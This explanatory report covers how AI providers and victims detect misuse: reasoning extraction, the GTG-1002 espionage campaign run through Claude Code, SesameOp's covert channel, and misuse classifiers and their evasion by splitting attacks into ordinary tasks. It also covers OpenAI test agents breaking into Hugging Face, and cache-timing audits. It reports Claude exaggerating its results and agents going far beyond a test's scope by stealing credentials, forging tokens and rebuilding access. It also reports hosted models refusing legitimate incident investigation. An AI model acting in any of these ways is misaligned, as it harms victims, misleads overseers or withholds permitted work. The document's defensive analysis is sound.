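The requests that exposed the reasoning went to cheaper models, which a provider worried about copying is likely to watch less closely than its most capable ones. If the blocks came from public logs, the person extracting the reasoning never had to contact the stronger model. The provider's logs for that model would contain only the original developer's session, perhaps from months earlier, with nothing suspicious in it.

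Traffic to the cheaper model was also easy to overlook. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 pieces of reasoning with Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, less than many businesses spend on a model in a month. Each request carried a valid key and a genuine block, and continuing a conversation on a cheaper model was normal.

A provider has to track blocks from one endpoint to another to notice the activity. When it issues a block, it can record the block's fingerprint, the account and the model without keeping any of the text. It can then raise an alert when an account sends back blocks that the account never received. Practically all of the 315,320 blocks in the researchers' scan would have triggered this alert, because other people's sessions had produced them. The alert would also flag some innocent users, such as a company that spreads its work over several accounts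 or a student who resumes a published session.

Once a provider ties blocks to accounts, its API rejects these requests, but the rejections are still worth counting. A developer trying to resume an old session might cause two or three, while an account working through thousands of other people's logs will cause thousands, whichever model it uses.

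## Working accounts used for intrusion: GTG-1002 and SesameOp, 2025

In two cases from 2025, intruders used working accounts at AI providers to attack other organisations rather than the providers themselves. One group had Anthropic's model Claude do much of the work of breaking into its targets' networks. Another used an OpenAI account to pass messages to malware, without sending a prompt to a model. Anthropic noticed the first group itself, but OpenAI learned of the second from Microsoft.

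### What Anthropic noticed in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands and other programs. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators chose the targets and wrote software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude.

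Each task looked legitimate by itself, because many engineers check whether a password works or list the services on a network. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it doesn't describe the alert or say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown.

During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It identified roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports at least 30 breaches, but that figure seems to be the number of targets.

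Banning accounts one by one warns the operators that they have been noticed. Anthropic later preferred to map a whole network of distillation accounts before acting on it. A few days' delay does limited harm when the accounts are copying a model's answers, but it could be serious when intruders are inside a government network.

The transcripts were also unreliable as evidence. Claude often exaggerated its results, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. A provider that finds a successful intrusion reported in a transcript therefore still has to check whether it happened.

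### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

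The estimate leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people, and described it as neither fully automatic nor fully agentic.

High speed is good evidence that a program is sending the requests, but a software company with many coding agents can also send several per second. The group's schedule wouldn't have stood out either because, according to Klein, it mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. The strongest evidence was the order and content of the requests. Maintenance work probably wouldn't involve mapping a network, collecting its passwords, copying a database and then sorting the contents by their value to a spy.

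### Criticism of the missing indicators

Anthropic's November report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion, such as a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report offered no actionable intelligence and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* accused Anthropic of showing off what its AI could do without giving defenders anything to use.

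Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted more detail, including prompts, code samples and failures. She pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. A chemical manufacturer with no such agreement can't check whether it was also a target. Outsiders also can't test the attribution to China, which Klein said rested partly on evidence he couldn't reveal. Not publishing the indicators is somewhat less harmful because, as Beaumont pointed out, the attackers used familiar tools, which a well-monitored target had a chance of spotting anyway.

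Anthropic had changed its practice by September 2026, when its report listed network addresses and domains for several groups. An Associated Press article carried by WDBO says the report also included pieces of malicious code and prompts.

### How SesameOp used OpenAI as a mailbox

Malware on a hacked computer usually needs instructions from the intruder, which arrive over a channel called command and control. Security staff often find this channel by looking for computers that contact an unfamiliar server. A connection to OpenAI is much less likely to attract attention in a company whose staff use OpenAI's models.

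In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team investigated an intrusion in which the attackers had kept their access for several months. The team found that the attackers had tampered with some of the victim's software development tools. It then searched for other tools that loaded unusual files and found a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting control of a computer. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) reports that the backdoor exchanged messages with its operators through OpenAI's Assistants API.

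This API let developers create custom assistants and keep their descriptions, instructions and conversations on OpenAI's servers between requests. The intruders needed only the storage. They left an encrypted instruction as a message, along with an assistant whose description signalled that a task was waiting. The malware, which contained an OpenAI API key, regularly checked the list of assistants. When it found a task, it fetched the message, deleted it from OpenAI's servers and carried out the instruction on the infected computer. It then posted the encrypted result as a new message and created another assistant to signal that it was ready.

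SesameOp used a working API key to read and delete messages in the key's own account, and the service stored text as intended. Two people sharing an email account could communicate in much the same way by leaving each other drafts. Microsoft therefore describes SesameOp as misuse of built-in features, and says it involved no vulnerability or misconfiguration.

Microsoft passed its findings to OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and account that the intruders had apparently used. The account had made only limited API calls and hadn't used any of OpenAI's models. The intruders had been on the victim's network for months but could have started using OpenAI's API later, so it's unknown how long they used it before OpenAI identified the account.

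OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026 and replace it with the Responses API, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*. That would close this channel, but intruders can pass messages through almost any service that stores text for its customers.

### Why one monitor would not catch both

| | GTG-1002 | SesameOp |
|---|---|---|
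| Use of AI models | Thousands of requests at the peak | None |
| Readable content | Tasks that together formed an intrusion | Little, because the messages were encrypted |
| Unusual behaviour | Sequence of tasks, sustained speed | Creating, reading and deleting stored items without using a model |
| Who noticed | The provider | Microsoft, on the victim's network |

A content classifier that reads prompts and answers had nothing to examine in the SesameOp account. Running it on stored messages wouldn't have helped much, since the text was encrypted. Alerts on high spending would also have missed the account.

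The request log is more useful here. A provider can look for accounts that make, for example, 5,000 storage requests in a week and no model requests. Few customers have a reason to pay for an AI service and use it only for storage. Exceptions include developers testing their code and companies whose abandoned software still checks for messages every minute. The provider can narrow the search to accounts that also delete most items soon after reading them, or that store text that looks random, as encrypted data does. It can also use counts like these under zero retention.

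Unlike OpenAI, the victim can see which program on its computers is connecting to OpenAI's API. Microsoft published a query that counts, for each program, how many devices have connected to the API and on how many days. A connection from a coding assistant is normal, but one from a build tool that has never used AI is worth investigating.

### Checking single exchanges in two stages

Since 2025, providers have added several kinds of checks for misuse of their models. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security software, describes a two-stage monitor on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower model then checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. If these classifiers predict harmful text,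 the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to continue.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5. In a separate post, NeuralTrust says a probe that reads the model's activations screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a language model trained as a classifier.

An example with invented numbers shows why two stages help. The first stage catches 95 per cent of harmful exchanges and flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Of the exchanges that reach it, the second stage blocks 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Together they block

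$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$$

of harmful exchanges and

$$0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.1\%$$

of harmless ones. The expensive second model has to read only about 2 per cent of the traffic. But it can't recover anything that the first stage missed, so the provider should set the first stage to flag generously.

Companies publish figures for parts of their defences, and readers can easily mistake these for the performance of the whole. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures describe what the models learned in training, and a classifier might stop some of the requests that they accept.

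The comparison probably also overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, in tests of this kind, automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier models. Those models therefore score badly, and their scores don't represent ordinary traffic. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

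### Following sessions and accounts

To catch a campaign like GTG-1002's, a monitor has to follow requests over time. Longer context takes more compute to process, and providers don't apply it equally to all users. OpenAI says its safeguards now handle context across conversations better, and that its monitors process more of this context for high-risk users. Astra also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. These measures focus effort where it is most likely to matter, but they apply only once an account looks risky, and attackers can delay that by splitting an attack into ordinary tasks.

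Software could make a long session manageable by condensing every few hundred requests into a paragraph on the apparent goal, the systems involved and the results. A classifier could then process the paragraphs in order. The summary of a sequence like GTG-1002's would take up a page or two. It should separate a user's claims, such as having permission to test a network, from what the requests show. The model's reported successes should also be treated with caution, because Claude often exaggerated.

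Anthropic has used summaries of whole accounts for research. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's summarised activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model had contributed and what harm had resulted or could result. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Somebody who has written working malware but has no known victim would count as harmless. Guru and colleagues add the factors instead, because a provider wants to notice this person before there is a victim. Adding them also gives a high score to some accounts whose users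 would never have hurt anybody.

GTG-1002 scored 100, but the number of techniques it used would not have singled it out. It used 30, compared with a median of 16, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27). The best single sign of high risk was lateral movement, which means moving from one computer on a network to others. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

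The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study is useful for deciding which banned accounts were most dangerous, but it doesn't measure a detector's error rates, because the sample consists entirely of accounts that Anthropic had caught and understood well enough to classify. Measuring those rates would require knowing how many attackers the company missed and how often legitimate security testers ask for help with lateral movement.

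OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which discussed how the operation kept itself hidden. Work reports contain nothing that a filter for harmful content is meant to flag, but a reviewer who reads the whole account will learn a lot from them.

Stolen keys make account-level review harder because a summary of the account covers both its owner and whoever is using the stolen key. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' own.

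Reviews can also come too late to stop an attack. The same report describes a criminal who used one stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ban the next morning would have prevented only further attacks from that account. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited requests as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware.

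### What providers gain from sharing

Tracing the account used by SesameOp required both companies, because Microsoft had the malware containing the key and OpenAI could match the key to an account. Providers also get information from outside the industry. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different AI models for different parts of their work. One provider may see only the code and another only the phishing emails. Linking accounts, as Anthropic does to find distillers, doesn't help unless companies compare what they find.

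Indicators can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it. A published file fingerprint might then be useless within a day. Descriptions of behaviour probably last longer, because changing how an operation works takes more effort than rebuilding a file.

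Threat reports are a poor guide to how much misuse providers catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, but the number it missed is unknown. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and novel, and that they don't represent typical misuse.

### Legitimate security work that gets blocked

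Security staff search for flaws, write code to prove they are real and test whether an intruder could use them, so their requests can be identical to an attacker's. One group in Anthropic's September report, whose members included two Chinese computing students, looked for unknown flaws in a security product and tested them in its own laboratory, as many respected researchers do for a living. The group also tried to break into foreign governments' systems, and a monitor would have had to connect the two activities to distinguish the group from legitimate researchers.

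OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, tasks with no obvious connection to security, and long-running agents. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks whether the model itself is exceeding its authority. If that monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API the task stops, so a customer's program has to handle the interruption.

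Anthropic has tried to set limits by type of work. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for flaws, but its classifiers block searches of compiled programs, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and writing exploits. Treating source code and compiled programs differently makes some sense, because a company usually has the source code of its own software, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. But the restriction also blocks defenders who need to examine a supplier's program or malware. In Anthropic's own applications, the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

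Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than those on Claude Fable 5. The figure doesn't show how many of the avoided interventions would have been mistakes and how many would have stopped an attack. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

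Both companies now make exceptions for vetted users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can lift blocks for penetration testers and researchers. OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that Daybreak members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer risky requests with legitimate uses. Vetting is a reasonable approach because no classifier can determine from a request alone whether its purpose is legitimate. But defenders have to apply before an emergency, and they may not expect to need the exception, as Hugging Face discovered when it tried to use hosted models to investigate an attack in July 2026. The provider also has to check that the approved person is still the one using the account.

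## Alerts that did not lead to action: Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, needed help from hosted models because intruders had just spent a weekend inside its production systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the finding that the intruders were OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking ability.

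Unlike DeepSeek, McKinsey and Lovable, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its security tools picked up signs of it while the agents were still spreading, but staff didn't cut off the agents' access until 13 July, about two and a half days after the break-in.

### Why an upload is also an entry point

When somebody uploads a dataset, Hugging Face shows a preview and makes the contents searchable. A program called a worker does this by opening the dataset on the company's servers, reading the settings that came with it and loading the data. The uploader can therefore influence what the worker does inside the company's network, much as a customer's prompt influences a model.

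Unlike a prompt, an upload can pass the gateway without anything examining its contents. The worker opens it later, behind the gateway, often with credentials for internal systems. The API log shows only that an account uploaded a dataset. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset processing gets almost no security scrutiny because companies concentrate on their applications and treat the processing as background infrastructure.

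*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian IT company noze, explains two weaknesses that the agents exploited in the worker. First, a dataset's settings could name files on the worker's own disk as the source of the data. Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a dataset could use but not which local files, so the worker read its own configuration, including access tokens, and returned it as if it were rows of data. Second, an injection flaw made the worker run part of the settings as a program.

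The agents also had working accounts. According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset on 10 July. Secret scanning could help catch exposed credentials like these, and a company that hosts public text can scan each file as it arrives.

A safer worker would open each dataset in a temporary environment that holds no credentials and can't reach internal systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises companies to isolate anything that executes code. The agents could still have used both flaws in such an environment, but they would have found little worth stealing.

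### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. The table gives noze's daily counts.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparing a base outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into workers and internal clusters |
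| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, removing traces |

Most of the actions on the first two days apparently took place on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face couldn't see them. On Saturday the agents began reading workers' files and then running their own commands. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

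At 22:43 UTC that evening, according to noze, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several internal clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together. The credential belonged to a shared account that a setup error had given far too many rights. OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to having administrator access to multiple clusters. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, source code and staff messaging system.

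Most of these steps would have been familiar to a security team. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, says its existing rules look for this kind of behaviour. That claim is easy to make after reading a victim's timeline, but it is plausible. Workers that open datasets do a narrow, repetitive job, so a request from one of them for an administrator's credentials is much easier to recognise as abnormal than a customer sending more prompts than usual.

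### Two accounts of the detection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's own AI, a language model, separates real signals from daily noise in security telemetry, and that correlating those signals revealed the compromise.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It is less flattering, according to noze's summary, which says that several security tools produced signals, including one that watches running programs and another that collects security logs in one place. But the alerts were rated too low in severity, and nobody had a unified view of the attack while it was running.

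Both accounts can be true if the correlation came too late. The last part of noze's summary can't be entirely literal, because staff understood enough to cut the agents' network access before the last recorded action, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. More likely, the tools recorded separate warnings over the weekend, and Hugging Face connected them only near the end. The July notice also lists a new arrangement for getting serious alerts to staff within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face would have had less reason to announce this if alerts had reached staff that quickly that Saturday.

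The notice doesn't give the hour of detection, but on Thursday 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* says the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems. Counting back from the last action puts the break-in at around 2 a.m. UTC on Saturday. If Hugging Face noticed between midnight and 14:14 on Monday, detection took about 46 to 60 hours.

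That was fast compared with Lovable's 76 days, but the agents had gained control of internal clusters in less than 13 hours, so even a team that reviewed its alerts every morning might have been too late.

The estimate covers the time from the break-in to when staff understood there had been an intrusion. Counting only to the first automated alert would give a shorter time, perhaps only hours. But a company that measured detection this way could report a quick response even if its staff did not act on the alert for a whole weekend.

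### How alerts reach a person

A triage pipeline reduces a large number of security events to a few that need immediate attention. Hugging Face's exact rules aren't public, so the example below uses invented scores and invented events that resemble the stages of this intrusion.

The pipeline first collects events from different tools in a common format. Each record needs the time, the machine, the identity (the account or credential that acted) and what happened. A language model or a set of fixed rules then scores each event from 0 to 100 according to how suspicious it looks on its own.

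Next comes correlation, which groups events that may belong to the same incident. The software looks for the same identity or the same machine within a set period and combines the scores. One simple formula is

$$S = 100\left(1-\prod_i\left(1-\frac{s_i}{100}\right)\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of each event and $\prod$ means that the terms are multiplied together. Several moderate scores can then add up to a high one, but never to more than 100. Suppose the pipeline calls a person when a group reaches 80.

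| Time on Saturday | Event | Machine | Identity | Score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A dataset job reads a file outside its folder | Worker 17 | Dataset service | 30 | 30 |
| 13:40 | The job starts a command program | Worker 17 | Dataset service | 45 | 62 |
| 14:05 | The job requests the machine's cloud credentials | Worker 17 | Machine account | 40 | 77 |
| 20:30 | An administrator's credential appears on the worker | Worker 17 | Cluster connector | 50 | 88 |
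| 20:50 | The same credential lists what another cluster contains | Cluster B | Cluster connector | 40 | 93 |

No event reaches 80 by itself, so without correlation nobody would get a call. Together they cross the threshold at 20:30.

If the software groups events only by identity, the dataset service scores 62, the machine account 40 and the cluster connector 70, and again nobody gets a call. Grouping by machine works in this example, but an intruder who spreads the same steps over 41 workers can keep each machine's score low. The pipeline therefore needs to group events by both identity and machine, and to keep a record of which machine should be using each credential. If an administrator's credential then appears on the wrong machine, the pipeline can link the activity in the cluster to the worker it came from.

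Correlation can also group unrelated events. If all the workers use one service account, every harmless warning from any of them goes into the same group, and the group's score soon approaches 100. Giving each job its own short-lived identity avoids this. The formula also treats events as independent, but a routine software update can start programs and request credentials on every worker at once. The pipeline should therefore take the update schedule into account.

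The software then assigns a severity, which should reflect the possible damage as well as the score. A 50 per cent chance that someone has an administrator's credential is more urgent than near certainty that someone has opened a harmless test file. Some events should get the highest severity without any calculation. For example, a dataset worker has no reason to use an administrator's credential, so the alert should have the highest severity the first time it does.

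Finally, the pipeline calls or messages whoever is on duty, and tries another person if there is no reply. Each false alarm can wake someone. If the pipeline forms 2,000 harmless groups a day and wrongly rates 0.5 per cent of them as serious, it pages staff needlessly ten times a day. Staff may start to ignore the pages, or a manager may decide that all but the worst alerts can wait until Monday.

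A language model can help with scoring and setting severity because it can assess whether events make sense together. For example, it can flag a job that is meant to preview a dataset but is exploring clusters, even if nobody has written a rule for that combination. But an intruder writes some of the text in the logs and could use it for prompt injection, so the model should be able to raise an alert's severity but not lower the severity that a fixed rule has set.

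### Where the process broke down

Hugging Face's tools produced events during the intrusion. According to noze, the failure was in correlating those events and rating their severity. Paging depends on both, because a system that pages people only for serious alerts won't page anyone if it rates a serious alert as minor.

The new rule about paging within minutes therefore solves only part of the problem. Hugging Face says it also improved detection, but it doesn't explain in its notice how it now assigns severity or how many false alarms result. The company could test the whole process by running a harmless imitation of the intrusion on a Saturday night and measuring how long someone takes to respond.

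The agents left several patterns that a pipeline could use to detect them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and failed attempts often leave refusals or errors in a log. Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who wrote the technical timeline, told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which shows what a change would do without making it. A detector that waits for damage would miss such requests, so a better one would flag a worker's credential when it is used to test a series of permissions it had never used before.

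OpenAI says a script on the compromised workers also fetched new instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds. At that rate, one worker would make 17,280 requests for the same dataset in a day. Counting repeated requests would have helped detect this, but a list of suspicious websites wouldn't have, because the address was Hugging Face's own.

Outsiders could see some of this activity as it happened. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, describes a threat-monitoring service that recorded two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The service catalogued 544 items that the agents uploaded in less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face could have looked for the same activity by checking whether its own workers were uploading to public datasets.

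Searching the logs for known passwords would have been less effective because the agents compressed and encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

### Cutting off access and repairing the systems

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. The agents had also taken a signing key, which Hugging Face's systems used to show that an identity token was genuine, so they could create valid tokens of their own.

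A company that cancels stolen tokens one at a time can't keep up with an intruder who makes new ones, so it has to replace the signing key. It can also keep a list of the tokens it has issued and raise an alert when a valid token isn't on the list.

Hugging Face closed both flaws in the dataset worker, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on which programs its clusters may start. noze adds that workers can no longer reach the internal service that hands out a machine's cloud credentials. This block also improves monitoring, because any future attempt to reach the service should produce a refusal, and refusals are rare on that system.

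### Using AI to investigate 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The company explained that it matched these with records from its API and its workers (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups.

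Hugging Face had AI agents reconstruct the order of events from records of 17,600 actions, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. At two minutes per action, one person would have needed about 587 hours, or almost 15 working weeks, to read the records by hand.

The company first tried models through commercial APIs. The work required sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards, which include the misuse classifiers described earlier, blocked the requests. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused much of the work. In Hugging Face's view, the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

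Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no provider can block a request. The model decoded most of the hidden messages and helped build software for examining the records. Because it ran in-house, Hugging Face also didn't have to send logs full of working credentials to an outside company.

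Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose and test, before an emergency, a model they can run themselves. This is sensible, though easier for a company that already has specialised computers and staff who run large models. A smaller company could reserve suitable machines in advance or apply for a provider's programme for vetted security staff. In either case, it should test the model on realistic attack data, since a model that answers general security questions may still refuse to analyse a real attack.

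The investigators also have to check the model's work, because a model can invent a connection between two events or miss a stolen credential that still works. Staff can compare a sample of its conclusions with the original records, and replace every credential that an affected machine could reach, whether or not the model found evidence of theft. OpenAI's August report provided another check, because it drew on records of the same agents from their side.

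### What the agents reached

The agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, and found some. Schneier quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. The table combines Hugging Face's findings, as Schneier and noze report them, with OpenAI's.

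| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did | What investigators ruled out or didn't find |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' models, datasets and apps | Accessed five datasets | Effects on any others |
| Database behind the dataset service | Read it, including records of searches | Changes or bulk copying |
| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to one | Any change that reached a released product |
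| Internal machines | Gained administrator-level access | – |

According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its source code, but OpenAI says that the agents modified a private repository and started its automated checks. OpenAI also says that the proposed change was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached production. Both accounts could be right if Hugging Face's review covered only what remained afterwards.

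OpenAI also describes agents reading rows from private datasets, including ten rows from a dataset for evaluating models. These rows may belong to the five datasets that Hugging Face counted. Dubach warns against reading too much into such findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. For example, investigators found no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, but that doesn't mean nothing left the company.

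The list of affected systems grew after July. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, analyzed more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had hidden in public web links. It found that the agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack. The 80,000 pieces include duplicates and attempts on other targets, so they can't be compared with the 17,600 actions.

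Hugging Face told the researchers that the material matched what it had already found, but that it hadn't known about this list of links. The links had been public for more than two months, and some contained the company's API keys. Hugging Face had cancelled those keys in July, so anyone who found the links after that could not use the keys.

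## How providers test their own endpoints and report what they find

Hugging Face's tools could detect the intruding agents because the agents ran commands and used stolen credentials. Some leaks produce no such events. For example, an API might reveal one customer's text to another only through how quickly it returns a correct answer. Every log entry would look normal, so the provider would have to test for the leak to find it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* and ran it from outside on 17 companies' APIs. A provider could run it on its own API with two ordinary accounts. One test of a cheap chat model cost the researchers less than $10.

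### Why a fast reply can reveal someone else's prompt

Before a language model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt. For each token, it computes a set of numbers that it uses again for every later token. In most chat models, these numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 3,000 tokens produce the same numbers for those tokens. In prompt caching, the provider keeps the numbers for a while and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. The reply begins sooner and costs less to produce. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes 90 per cent off the price of reused tokens on its GPT-5 models.

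The match has to be exact from the first token. A prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse work done for "The quick brown fox jumps", but "A quick brown fox jumps" can't.

The privacy risk depends on who shares the cache. If each customer has a separate cache, customers can learn only about their own past prompts from a fast reply. If all customers share one cache, a stranger can send a text and conclude from a fast reply that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. For example, the stranger could send a document that may be the secret instructions of a popular chatbot. A fast reply would suggest that the document is genuine and in use, but would not reveal who is using it.

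### Comparing two sets of response times

Gu and colleagues used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. The victim account sent the same prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, in case the provider spread requests over several servers with separate caches. The attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and asked for a one-token reply, so that almost all of the response time was spent on the prompt. For comparison, the researchers timed prompts of fresh random letters, which could not be in any cache. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order, so that network delays would affect both.

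If the two accounts don't share a cache, both sets of timings come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

$$D = \max_t\left[F_{\text{repeat}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\right]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of replies that arrive within time $t$. This example uses ten invented timings of each kind, in milliseconds. The repeated text takes 210, 220, 230, 240, 250, 260, 280, 300, 450 and 490. The new text takes 410, 430, 440, 450, 460, 470, 480, 500, 520 and 540.

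| Within | Repeated text | New text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 300 ms | 80% | 0% | 0.8 |
| 450 ms | 90% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 540 ms | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.8. The two slow replies to repeated text could have come from a server that hadn't cached it. If caching had no effect, every ordering of the 20 timings would be equally likely, and a gap of at least 0.8 in this direction would occur in about one test in 1,000.

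Gu and colleagues required much stronger evidence, with odds of less than one in 100 million. Ten timings of each kind cannot meet that standard, even if every repeat is faster than every new text, but with 250 of each, a gap of about 0.3 is enough.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The researchers found no sign of caching in the response times of DeepSeek's API, even though the API reported how many tokens it had taken from its cache.

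### What the audits found

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers they tested. Seven shared a cache among all customers on at least one model: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the affected model was an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

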